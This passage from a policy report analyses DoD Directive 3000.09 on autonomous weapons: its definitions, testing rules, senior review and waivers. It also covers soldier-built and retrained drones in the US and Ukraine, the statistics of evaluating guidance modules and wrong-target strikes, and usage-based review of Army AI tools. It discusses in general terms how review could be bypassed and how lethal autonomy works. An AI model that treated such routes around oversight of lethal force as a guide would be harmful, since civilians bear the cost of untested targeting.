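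## The autonomous weapons directive and its senior review

When a weapon picks its own targets, no soldier can reject a false one before it fires. The Pentagon has had a separate policy for such weapons since November 2012, and the current version is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing of weapons with autonomous functions and adds a review by top officials for some of them. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it doesn't ban any type of weapon. Few locally built tools come close to requiring the senior review, but a brigade could make a drone subject to it by changing one setting.

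### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

A weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can stop but which need no permission to fire. Horowitz's example is Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the Navy has used to protect ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it, but can switch it to automatic when too many missiles arrive at once.

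A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only what an operator has chosen. Its software may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, as long as a person decides what to attack. A homing missile that locks on after launch also counts if its crew fire it in a way that makes it likely the seeker will detect only the chosen target.

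The operator may choose a group instead of a single target, which makes the boundary harder to draw. Under the directive, the group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and can't be a general class or model of vehicle, such as any T-72. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a more difficult case. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The drones could hunt for them one by one, but nobody could be sure that a tank they found had belonged to the formation. The directive requires a weapon to stop, or get new input from its operator, if it can't finish within the time and area the commander intended. Tight limits on both would reduce the problem but not remove it.

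The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets by itself, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended" not to. This wording leaves room for argument about weapons that can do more than their users allow. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, but according to Just Security an operator makes the final decision to attack.

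Neither definition requires a "human in the loop". Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Horowitz writes that a commander can exercise that judgment by authorising a mission before launch. Yet in June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz writes that his office deliberately left "human in the loop" out of the directive. A brigade that relied on the official's statement would follow a stricter rule than the written one.

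### Testing before use and after changes

The testing rules apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon acquired it and whether or not DOT&E oversees it. They therefore cover a weapon that a brigade builds in its own workshop, which the instruction on operational testing does not. The service has to verify the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for behaviour that nobody designed, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data.

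Any change after the initial operational test requires more testing to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features. Testers are to use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible. If a change creates a new "operating state", DOT&E can order tests of that state. If the change alters how the weapon moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives machine learning as an example of how a weapon's operating state can change and so require new tests. The directive never uses the term "machine learning", and its wording does not clearly cover a retrained model. Suppose a drone can be searching, tracking or attacking. Retraining its recognition model leaves those three states in place, but the drone may now start tracking school buses. An engineer who read the clause on operating states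 literally could report that they had not changed. The general duty to test changes would still apply, but it requires only "appropriate" testing, which makes it easier to decide that a brief check is enough.

Much of this retesting depends on direction from DOT&E, which doesn't normally oversee what brigades do to their equipment. The services have their own duty to test changes, so the responsibility would fall on the Army. The directive doesn't specify how far down the Army can delegate it.

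### Who has to approve what

An official can use a flowchart in the directive to find out whether a weapon needs senior review. It comes down to four questions, and if the answer to any of them is yes, the ordinary rules are enough:

1. Is the weapon intended only for semi-autonomous use, or does an earlier senior review already cover it because it is not substantially different from what officials approved then?
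2. Does it attack only equipment, under an operator's supervision, to defend a base, vehicle or ship with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks?
3. Does it attack only equipment, under an operator's supervision, to defend a remotely piloted or autonomous vehicle or vessel?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

If every answer is no, three officials have to approve the weapon before formal development and three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. A working group supports them, with members from DOT&E, CDAO, the general counsel's office and elsewhere.

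Before development, the officials check the design and the plans, including how the weapon will limit risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they require test results from realistic conditions, a completed legal review, trained operators, clear controls for switching functions off, and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's data and surroundings. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour.

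A weapon that a unit builds itself may never come up for the first approval. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, which a brigade workshop is unlikely to hold. Horowitz adds that the directive places no limits on research, prototypes or experiments. The second approval is harder to avoid, because fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however it was acquired. A brigade could test an autonomous drone in an exercise without senior review, but would need approval before taking it to war.

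The exemptions for defence may be wider than they look. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, Zachary Kallenborn of George Mason University imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval, provided it did not target people. But Breaking Defense pointed out that tanks usually have people inside, and Kallenborn found the wording vague. The exemption for unmanned vehicles also does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, which makes it easier to apply broadly.

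Paul Scharre of CNAS noted that another change in 2023 lets the exemption for defending bases cover weapons located away from the base. Breaking Defense inferred that such a weapon could keep firing after it lost contact with a distant supervisor. That reading is doubtful, since the exemption requires operator supervision, and the glossary describes supervised weapons as designed to let operators intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive would be clearer if it required the weapon to stop when the link fails.

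The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the four officials involved requests it. The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the provision when it called for more transparency. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

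The defence law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Barrier Removal Board might offer another way to avoid the review, because the review is a Pentagon policy and the board can waive requirements that are not based on statute. It is unclear whether Congress would be told about such an exemption, since the law refers to waivers issued under the directive.

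### How often officials have used the review

In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon "has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Congressional Research Service (2019) said this was because the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense noted that the statement would also be true if weapons that needed the review had received waivers. But before the directive was rewritten in 2023, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the Pentagon had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

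DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson repeatedly declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon after the directive's new version came into force. At a conference that August, a senior official said "we have started that process" but indicated that the details were classified, so at least one review had probably begun by mid-2023. The 2019 statement, though still widely quoted, is weak evidence about what has happened since.

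Congress should know more than the public does, because since fiscal 2025 the law has required a yearly report to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The requirement runs until the end of 2029. None of the public statements indicate how long a review takes or whether officials have ever refused a weapon, so a brigade commander who needs a drone within a month can't tell whether the review is a realistic option.

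### The update that the White House ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, the memorandum on AI in national security that also ordered standard test methods. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. By early December the Pentagon appeared not to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. Officials may have finished an update without releasing it, but an existing law would then require them to tell the defense committees within 30 days what had changed and why.

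The Pentagon is reorganising its drone forces. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and an internal memo two months later set 1 October 2027 for the start of its initial operations. The memo's deadlines, as reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), cover matters such as career fields for robotics and the choice of a commander, but not a revised directive. The command's approved mission includes helping the force to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems, so it will need to know which ones require senior review.

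NSPM-11 requires the update to be consistent with the memorandum's general policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. This is hard to reconcile with one of the main military reasons for autonomy, which is that jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator. The update could accept limits set before launch as a form of control, as the current directive effectively does, or require a working link for certain targets.

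Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the Pentagon would rush into a policy without considering the consequences, and wrote to Hegseth for details. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, was more worried that any policy would be out of date within six months. Horowitz was less concerned about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he favoured a law to keep humans central to decisions about force. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the memorandum leaves open who has the authority to set the limits. He wants Congress to write the revised rules into law.

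The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed something similar in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which would make the current review process a legal requirement and create a repository for failures and near misses, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets. DOT&E would have to check that the weapons work as expected, even though the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon.

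### A new model for an approved drone

A hypothetical brigade has an armed drone that the Army has tested and approved as a semi-autonomous weapon. The operator picks a vehicle on the screen and the drone homes in on it, even if jamming cuts the link. The recognition software does badly in snow, so when winter comes the brigade loads a model it has retrained on its own images.

If the operator still picks every target, the drone remains semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. But the new model changes the weapon, so the Army has to test it and have lawyers review the change. Besides running the usual regression test, testers should check what the drone does when it briefly loses sight of its target. On a range, two vehicles could swap places behind smoke while the drone, with an inert warhead, homes in on one of them. If it never switched to the wrong vehicle in 60 independent runs, the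 true rate would probably be below 5 per cent. A drone that did switch would still be semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what its users intend. Under the directive, the mistake would count as a failure and an unintended engagement.

Suppose the brigade also changes a setting so that a drone that loses its link will search the area and attack anything the model labels as a missile launcher. The operator has chosen a type of vehicle, not a particular one or a discrete group. That makes the drone an autonomous weapon, and no exemption covers such an attack. The brigade needs senior approval before it uses the drone in combat. If the drone is already in a combat theatre, the combatant commander, who runs operations there, must make sure nobody makes this change without that approval.

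The directive is right to treat this small change as creating a new weapon. Suppose the model mistakes one civilian truck in 100 for a launcher, and the drone sees 200 trucks on a flight. The chance that it mislabels at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

If an operator catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the chance that at least one gets past both the model and the operator is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

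The model is equally accurate in both cases, so a test of the model alone would not show the difference.

The decision is harder if the drone already has senior approval for autonomous attacks, for example on launchers in the desert. A new model needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what officials approved before. Adding fuel trucks to the list of targets would probably go beyond the approval. Retraining for the same launchers in snow might not, if the officials had expected the Army to use the drone in winter. The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference. The working group can advise, but only at the request of an appropriate representative of the service, so the brigade would first have to send its question up through the Army. If the brigade retrains its model every week,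 even a fast answer may be about a version it no longer uses.

### An agent that ranks targets

In the second invented case, which involves no drone, the staff of a division write an agent that reads intelligence reports and ranks 40 possible targets by importance. An officer reads the list, chooses what to attack and passes the orders to an artillery unit.

This agent doesn't need senior review, because a person chooses every target. It is less clear whether the directive applies at all. The directive excludes autonomous systems that "are not weapon systems" and leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to a separate Pentagon dictionary. A lawyer could reasonably regard the agent as office software that deals with targets, but another could point out that the directive lists showing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon.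 If the directive applies, the Army has to test the agent in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who plants false reports. Otherwise, the directive requires no such testing, and the division is left with the benchmark that the 2026 software instruction requires.

The staff could connect the agent to the artillery so that the guns fired on the top-ranked target unless the officer objected within 30 seconds. The agent and guns together would then select and engage targets without further input, making them an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. This weapon would need senior review because it would be used to attack rather than defend.

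The case is less obvious if the officer approves all 40 targets with one click after ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds per target. The system remains semi-autonomous because a person has formally selected each target, and the directive sets no minimum time for a decision. An evaluator could measure how much the officers are really deciding by giving two groups the same 40 practice targets, one in the agent's ranked order and the other in reverse. If the second group mostly approved whatever was at the top of its list, the officers would be relying more on the order than on the evidence for each target. The commander would then have good reason to doubt that they were exercising an appropriate level of judgment.

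### Whether decision software is itself a weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper written by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande after NSPM-11, argues that the directive should cover the software that connects sensors, targets and weapons. The paper says officials still tend to look for autonomy in the drone or missile, while the choice of target is moving into the software that commands the weapon. Its main evidence comes from Ukraine, which uses about 400 types of drone. Drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and a single strike can require three to six people. Delta, a Ukrainian system that began as a digital map made by volunteers, coordinates these drones. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to make decisions from detection to attack.

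They would therefore extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent, whether in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. They still want the United States to build this software quickly, own it, and measure where it fails before giving it more autonomy.

CSIS has a good argument for reviewing the software and the drones together. If a program assigns all the targets for 50 drones, and each drone attacks only the target it receives, an official who looked at one drone might call it semi-autonomous. That would be a mistake even under the present text, because the glossary defines an operator as a person, and no person chose the targets. The CSIS definition would make this explicit. It would also make it easier to require a new review when engineers change the program, which they may do far more often than they change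 the drones.

The paper is less convincing when it also includes every military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That phrase could cover an agent that decides the order in which mechanics repair howitzers. The Pentagon would then have to test a huge number of support tools as weapons, leaving testers less time for the agents that choose targets.

Other experts see less need for a new definition. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to clarify the existing terms, partly because a weapon's autonomy depends on how a military chooses to use it as well as on what it can do. Horowitz told NOTUS that his office wrote the directive's current version to adapt to new technology. A year before the CSIS paper, he had argued that the policy should focus on the human who authorises force. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS likewise placed responsibility with the operator and the chain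 of command, "not within the software itself". Holding commanders responsible gives them a reason to demand good tests, but a division commander can still accept responsibility for a ranking agent without knowing how often it puts a hospital on the list.

The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Just Security accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a network of systems instead of a single weapon, and that the directive is unclear about where agents that plan attacks fit. It calls for the update to assign them to a category. CSIS's main definition would not affect the division's ranking agent, because an officer still chooses what to attack. If the update classed such agents as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the Army would have to test the ranking agent in realistic conditions but would not need the signatures of three senior officials.

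## Drones built and modified by units in the United States and Ukraine

An American brigade needs approval from top Pentagon officials before it takes a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets into combat. Since July 2025, it has needed little more than its own colonel's approval for an ordinary small drone. Ukrainian brigades have even more freedom. Their soldiers modify drones in workshops near the front and often learn within days whether a change works, so combat is in effect their main test.

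### What colonels can approve

Hegseth's Department of Defense memo *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025) covers drones of up to 55 pounds. Most of its new powers go to officers of grade O-6 (colonels, or captains in the Navy). An Army captain, three grades lower, gets none of them. A colonel can grant a small drone an authority to operate, and can buy, test and train with laboratory prototypes, commercial products or airframes made by soldiers. Colonels can't delegate this authority to their battalion commanders.

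Several limits remain:

| Decision | Who makes it | Remaining limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security approval for a unit's own drone | The colonel | The drone must stay on a closed network, cut off from Pentagon networks |
| Choice of parts | The colonel | The law bars certain foreign suppliers, mainly Chinese, except for minimal quantities for purposes such as research and testing |
| Airworthiness | Usually nobody, because small drones are exempt "with few exceptions" | Local airspace and range rules |
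| Adding explosives | A weapons board, which must respond within 30 days | The board can still refuse |
| Testing an autonomous drone | The colonel, with the base commander | The drone must be non-lethal and the area controlled |
| Large purchases | The first general or admiral above the unit, after testing | The maker must be American and comply with the law |
| Software updates | The command, through a fast procedure | An automated cybersecurity check comes first |

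The airworthiness exemption also covers material release, the formal finding that equipment is safe and supportable enough to issue to troops. Hegseth reasons that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". He is right that it makes little sense to certify a cheap quadcopter like a helicopter carrying people. But armies also test munitions hard, partly so they don't explode in soldiers' hands. The comparison therefore supports fewer flight checks but does little to justify fewer checks on fuses, which the weapons boards can still demand.

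A small drone can inherit approval from its components. The Pentagon keeps a "Blue List" of approved drones, components and software, and everything on it has an authority to operate. Soldiers who build a drone from critical components on the list don't need to get the finished drone certified. But an approved radio can still interfere with an approved flight controller if somebody mounts them two centimetres apart. Hegseth's plan for the list includes user ratings, test results and lessons from training, so a unit could use it to warn others about such a fault.

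The rules on software are more worrying. Hegseth wants front-line troops to be able to modify drones within 24 hours and update their software within hours, and he wants daily flight data for "nightly model retraining". The required check before an update covers cybersecurity, but not whether the new model still recognises a truck. Constant retraining also prevents a test record from building up. If a brigade makes 40 flights a day and retrains every night, no version flies more than 40 times. Even if all 40 flights go perfectly, the true failure rate could be 7 per cent. A month of perfect flying would produce 1,200 flights spread across 30 different models.

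### Inside a brigade workshop

Soldiers at the 101st Airborne Division's EagleWerx workshop in Fort Campbell, Kentucky, design, print and assemble small quadcopters, reportedly for under $1,000 each. Sergeant Henry David Volpe of a Marine Corps maintenance battalion designed HANX, which the Marines described as their first 3D-printed drone to comply with the law on foreign parts. Compliance was a large part of the achievement because many of the cheapest drone parts are Chinese. Neither the division nor the Marine Corps appears to have published a crash rate.

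A workshop can find common faults with little testing. If a brigade builds 200 drones and ten have a badly soldered joint, soldiers who pick 20 at random and fly them hard for an afternoon have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one bad joint. If they find one, they can inspect the rest.

Flying shows much less about whether an explosive charge is safe. An arming circuit that fires early once in 1,000 flights would complete the same 20 flights without a mishap 98 per cent of the time, so somebody has to examine the circuit's design. If it can fire early only when two independent parts fail, and each fails once in 1,000 flights, the risk drops to one in a million per flight. Few brigades have an engineer who can confirm that the two failures are independent, which is the best reason to keep the weapons boards.

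The brigade might then add terminal guidance, which steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has picked. Because the pilot still chooses the target, the drone would be semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and the colonel could reasonably conclude that the limit on testing autonomous drones doesn't apply. The directive's testing requirements do apply, but the drone memo doesn't mention the directive, so a colonel who relied on the memo alone could miss them.

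### Who will set the standards

A year after he gave colonels these powers, Hegseth put one central manager in charge of most unmanned systems, including their AI and swarming software, through a Department of War memo of 29 June, *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The manager sets joint technical standards and safety certification standards, oversees operational testing, and can halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows. Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, described the change as another step in Hegseth's effort to field weapons faster.

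It is unclear how much of this applies to a brigade workshop. The safety standards cover "programs within the portfolio", and 200 drones that soldiers soldered together may not count as a programme. The memo cites the 2025 drone memo without cancelling it, so colonels seem to keep their powers. The office was also still filling senior posts in October, when it got a head of drone buying, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*.

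The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change the arrangement again. In April, Hegseth told Congress to expect a smaller "sub-unified" command. The Pentagon was then asking for about $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group, which had previously received roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that by September the plan was for a four-star command with "service-like authorities" that would link operators directly with companies. Hegseth wants decisions and money to move closer to frontline units.

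Project Agincourt, the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command, intends to measure success by how quickly troops get a usable solution to a problem in the field. Its leaders also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). They have not explained how they would measure imprecision.

Giving units more money while a central office sets the safety rules could work well. A brigade knows what it needs a drone to do, and a central office has the resources to test an arming circuit once for everybody. But the command's approved mission, which Vincent reported in December, doesn't mention testing or safety. Officials also haven't announced whether the command will take over standards from the portfolio manager. Project Agincourt's leaders planned to discuss the command's buying powers with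 Congress by the end of December. They noted that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't act.

Each service will also set up a component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). The Army has ordered a futures and autonomous systems command of its own, but had not announced its leader, location or starting date when Scanlon (2026) wrote *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* in October. A colonel who wants to know whether a new drone is safe may have several headquarters to ask, and it may be unclear which one decides.

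The Army's order adds posts for drone operators and robotics technicians to "all applicable Army units", according to *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push* (Demarest, 2026). This may do more for testing than the more conspicuous parts of the order, because a robotics technician could run the workshop's tests and keep the results, though one from a neighbouring brigade would be more independent.

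### A guidance module goes to the Ukrainian front

Most Ukrainian attack drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies by watching live video. The pilot often loses the picture over the last few hundred metres, because jamming gets stronger near the target or the drone drops behind a hill. A terminal guidance module is a small computer that takes over at that point. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows that patch of the image and steers towards it even after the link is lost. Target recognition and navigation aids of this general kind are already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS.

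A company that makes such a module tests it on a bench, then on a range against an old vehicle with a jammer running. It then gives a few dozen to a brigade it knows. The crews use them on real missions and report problems to the engineers, often in a chat group, and the engineers send back new software. Brigades also have workshops where soldiers swap radios, change antennas and print mounts for explosives. Russian jamming can change within weeks, so a module that works well may be nearly useless two months later.

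The Ministry of Defence normally has to codify the module before the state can buy it in quantity. Officials review the maker's documents and test results and give the product a stock number. The ministry has shortened this procedure during the war. Units can also get equipment through donations or with their own funds, so combat trials often come before codification. In the American system, approval is meant to come before use.

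Brave1, a programme the Ukrainian government started in 2023, helps small makers through these steps with grants, access to test ranges, advice from military experts and introductions to units. In 2025 it began inviting foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front. Each company trains a Ukrainian crew, usually online, and gets a report on how its weapon performed.

Brave1 also runs an online market where units choose their own equipment. They spend points earned by uploading video of their strikes, which officials check before awarding points according to the target. The market is a good way to find out what works, because crews choose drones they trust with their lives. But units earn nothing for video of a drone that crashed without hitting anything, and they have good reason not to upload video of one that hit a civilian vehicle. The uploaded videos are therefore good evidence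 that a drone can destroy a tank, but a poor basis for estimating how often it fails.

### How much terminal guidance helps

The best-known figures come from an earlier CSIS paper by Bondar, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). It estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A crew would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The estimate does not include the number of flights with and without autonomous navigation.

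Other figures for ordinary drones are higher. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, wrote in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack quadcopters failed to reach their target, depending on the place and the pilot, which means 20 to 40 per cent reached it. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served in a Ukrainian drone team, reported in the magazine *War on the Rocks* that 43 per cent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. When he included missions the team had to decline because of weather, jamming or broken equipment, the figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent.

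The benefit of guidance therefore depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. A rise from 15 to 75 per cent is fivefold, but a rise from 43 to 75 per cent is less than twofold. A maker could report a large gain from a module that has no effect by counting only launched drones for the new module but every requested mission for the old drones.

Skill can distort the comparison just as badly. Suppose experienced crews hit with 50 per cent of their drones and new crews with 20 per cent, and the module makes no difference to either. If experienced crews fly 80 per cent of the drones with modules but only 20 per cent of the others, the hit rates will be

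0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44% with the module, and

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26% without it.

The useless module would appear to add 18 percentage points. Units probably give scarce new equipment to their best crews first, so this could easily happen.

A brigade could avoid the problem by tossing a coin before each sortie to decide whether to switch the module on. About 160 sorties in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the hit rate from 30 to 45 per cent. A busy unit could fly that many in a week or two, against real jamming and an enemy who is trying to hide. No American range can test as well whether a module helps a drone hit something. Few commanders will want half their drones to fly with the module off, but when modules are scarce, some drones have to fly without one anyway, and choosing them at random doesn't reduce the number of modules in use.

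### Errors that nobody reports

Combat use gives much weaker evidence on whether the drone hit the right target, partly because wrong-target strikes are rare. To detect an increase in such strikes from 0.5 to 1 per cent with the same confidence, the brigade would need about 4,700 sorties in each group, and somebody would have to notice every error.

That second condition is the harder one. The error rate in a brigade's records is

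recorded rate = true rate × share of errors that crews notice and report.

Suppose a module steers to the wrong vehicle in 1 per cent of 5,000 strikes, or 50 times. If crews report one in ten of these errors, the record contains five, an apparent error rate of 0.1 per cent. A module with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent whose crews reported every error would produce the same record. Another 50,000 missions would not help distinguish the two modules.

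Crews miss errors for ordinary reasons. The software steers the drone when the link drops, which is also when the crew loses video. A second drone often watches from above, but its camera may show that a truck burned but not whose it was. On contested ground, nobody walks over to look. A crew that suspects a mistake may fear blame, especially if the victims were civilians or from their own side.

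An outside reviewer can estimate some of what is missing. Two analysts who don't talk to each other would watch all the surviving video from the same 1,000 flights, including the failures. If one finds 20 wrong-target strikes, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists, the likely total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the two analysts have found 25 cases, so about five are probably still missing. If both tend to miss the same cases, as they would when the video cuts out, more than five are missing. To cover flights where the video cuts out, the brigade needs either a recorder that survives the explosion, which no cheap drone has, or a test range where testers know what every vehicle is.

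### What an army at peace can copy

Much of the Ukrainian method depends on the war. Ukrainian units face targets and hostile jamming at the front every day, while an American brigade needs permission to jam a radio on its own base and may get a few days a year on a suitable range. Ukraine has closed its skies to civilian flights, and many civilians have left the areas where these drones search for targets, so a stray drone is less likely to hit a civilian there than around Fort Campbell, which has neighbours and passing aircraft. Ukrainian crews, unlike a brigade at Fort Campbell, also have assaults to stop, and they accept unreliable equipment because the alternative may be to have none.

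American units can copy the public ratings and the direct contact between crews and engineers. They can also fly drones against a team that tries to jam them, as Hegseth's memo recommends. But exercises won't match the hundreds of sorties that a Ukrainian brigade can compare.

Ukrainian soldiers could fairly reply that caution can also lead to deaths. If a unit flies 50 sorties a day and a module raises its hit rate from 30 to 45 per cent, a two-week delay means about 105 fewer hits. Some of those would have stopped vehicles on their way to attack the unit's own infantry. Over the same 700 sorties, an increase in wrong-target strikes from 0.5 to 1 per cent would mean three or four more such strikes. A commander might accept that risk in an empty tree line but should refuse it near a town where civilians still live.

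But the calculation depends on the length of the delay. If the same unit spent half a day on a range testing whether the software switches to the wrong vehicle, it would make about four fewer hits. Lives lost to delay are therefore a strong argument against approvals that take months, but a very weak one against a half-day test.

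## Which tools to review first: use, consequence or chance

The Pentagon could not give each of half a million agents even a half-day test, so somebody has to choose which tools get a proper review. They could start with the most widely used tools or those that could do the most harm, or they could pick tools at random.

### Joyce's registry

Joyce, the Army strategist, has proposed choosing which tools to review by how much they are used. He is mainly worried about waste, because useful tools disappear when their makers change posts and other units then build the same thing again. Joyce wants every approved platform to register each new tool automatically. Each entry would list the tool's builder and their unit, the problem it solves, the data it uses, how often it is used and its number of active users. The Army's Futures and Concepts Command would run a shared registry of entries from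 all the platforms.

Automatic registration would be useful whichever tools the Army then reviewed. When GAO checked 20 federal agencies' inventories of AI uses for fiscal 2022, it found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. A busy sergeant filling in a form would probably do no better. But one of Joyce's fields, the problem a tool solves, is hard to automate. A platform can count users by itself, but it can record the problem only if the builder writes it down or a language model works it out from the tool's instructions.

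A tool would get a formal review if people were still using it after ninety days, it ranked among the most-used tools on its platform, and at least two separate organisations had adopted it. Joyce gives no cut-off for the ranking. In operational units, the local Operational Data Team would first review the tool's effect on the mission and whether the unit could keep it running. Elsewhere, an expert from the organisation's data office could do this review. If the tool looked useful more widely, its sponsor could send it to the Combat Capabilities Development Command for a technical review.

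A tool that passed would get an owner, usually the Army organisation responsible for that kind of work. Engineers from the development command or the Army Software Factory would strengthen its security and keep it up to date. A few tools would eventually be used across the Army. Every office would have to search the registry before buying new software. It might then adopt a soldier's tool, develop one further, use one to show companies what the Army wants, or find nothing suitable and buy with more confidence. Joyce also points out that an existing award scheme could pay builders up to $25,000 for tools that save money.

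### What survival proves

Joyce argues that local tools must survive their makers moving away, other duties leaving no time for upkeep, and rival tools taking their users. A tool that does, he writes, "has already proven its worth under real conditions". It has certainly shown that people want it, which many official systems have not. But users can tell much more easily whether a tool saves them time than whether its answers are right.

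The US Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* gives an example in which an AI model based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual. The person preparing the test noticed only because they were an expert on the subject. Most people ask an agent about a regulation because they are not experts, so a popular agent could make the same mistake for months unnoticed.

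When soldiers have little time for upkeep, the worse tool can be the one that survives. Suppose two soldiers have each built an agent that answers questions about leave. One replaces the uploaded regulation whenever it changes, and the other never does. When both get busy, the first soldier withdraws her agent because she knows it will soon be out of date. The other agent keeps answering from the old edition, and appears in the registry to be the more successful tool.

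Ninety days is also a long time to wait for a review. If people use an agent 20 times a day and it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, it will give about 18 wrong answers in the 90 days before it can qualify. The Army suspended VECTOR within days of the message that promoted it, according to DefenseScoop, so VECTOR would have been far too new to qualify.

Some dangerous tools would never be used widely enough to qualify. Suppose six people on a division's artillery staff use an agent to check planned strikes against a list of hospitals and other protected sites. The agent will never be among the most-used tools on its platform, and other organisations might never adopt it, but people may die if it misses a hospital.

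Usage does matter when reviewers estimate risk, because a popular tool has more chances to do damage:

expected harm = uses × chance of a wrong answer × chance that nobody catches it × cost of the mistake.

Joyce's registry would measure the first term, how often each tool is used. If an agent that drafts award citations is used 5,000 times a month and the strike-checking agent 20 times, the citation agent is used 250 times as often. With equal error rates and equally careful users, the citation agent should be reviewed first only if missing a hospital is less than 250 times as bad as a flawed citation.

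Joyce designed his trigger to find tools that deserve support, and it would probably do that well. It would fail only if the Army also relied on it as a safety check. The US Congress made a similar compromise in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence law. It told the Pentagon's new assessment team to match its scrutiny to the risk of each use, but the 500-user minimum for compulsory assessment would exempt the strike-checking agent.

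### Asking builders how much harm a tool could do

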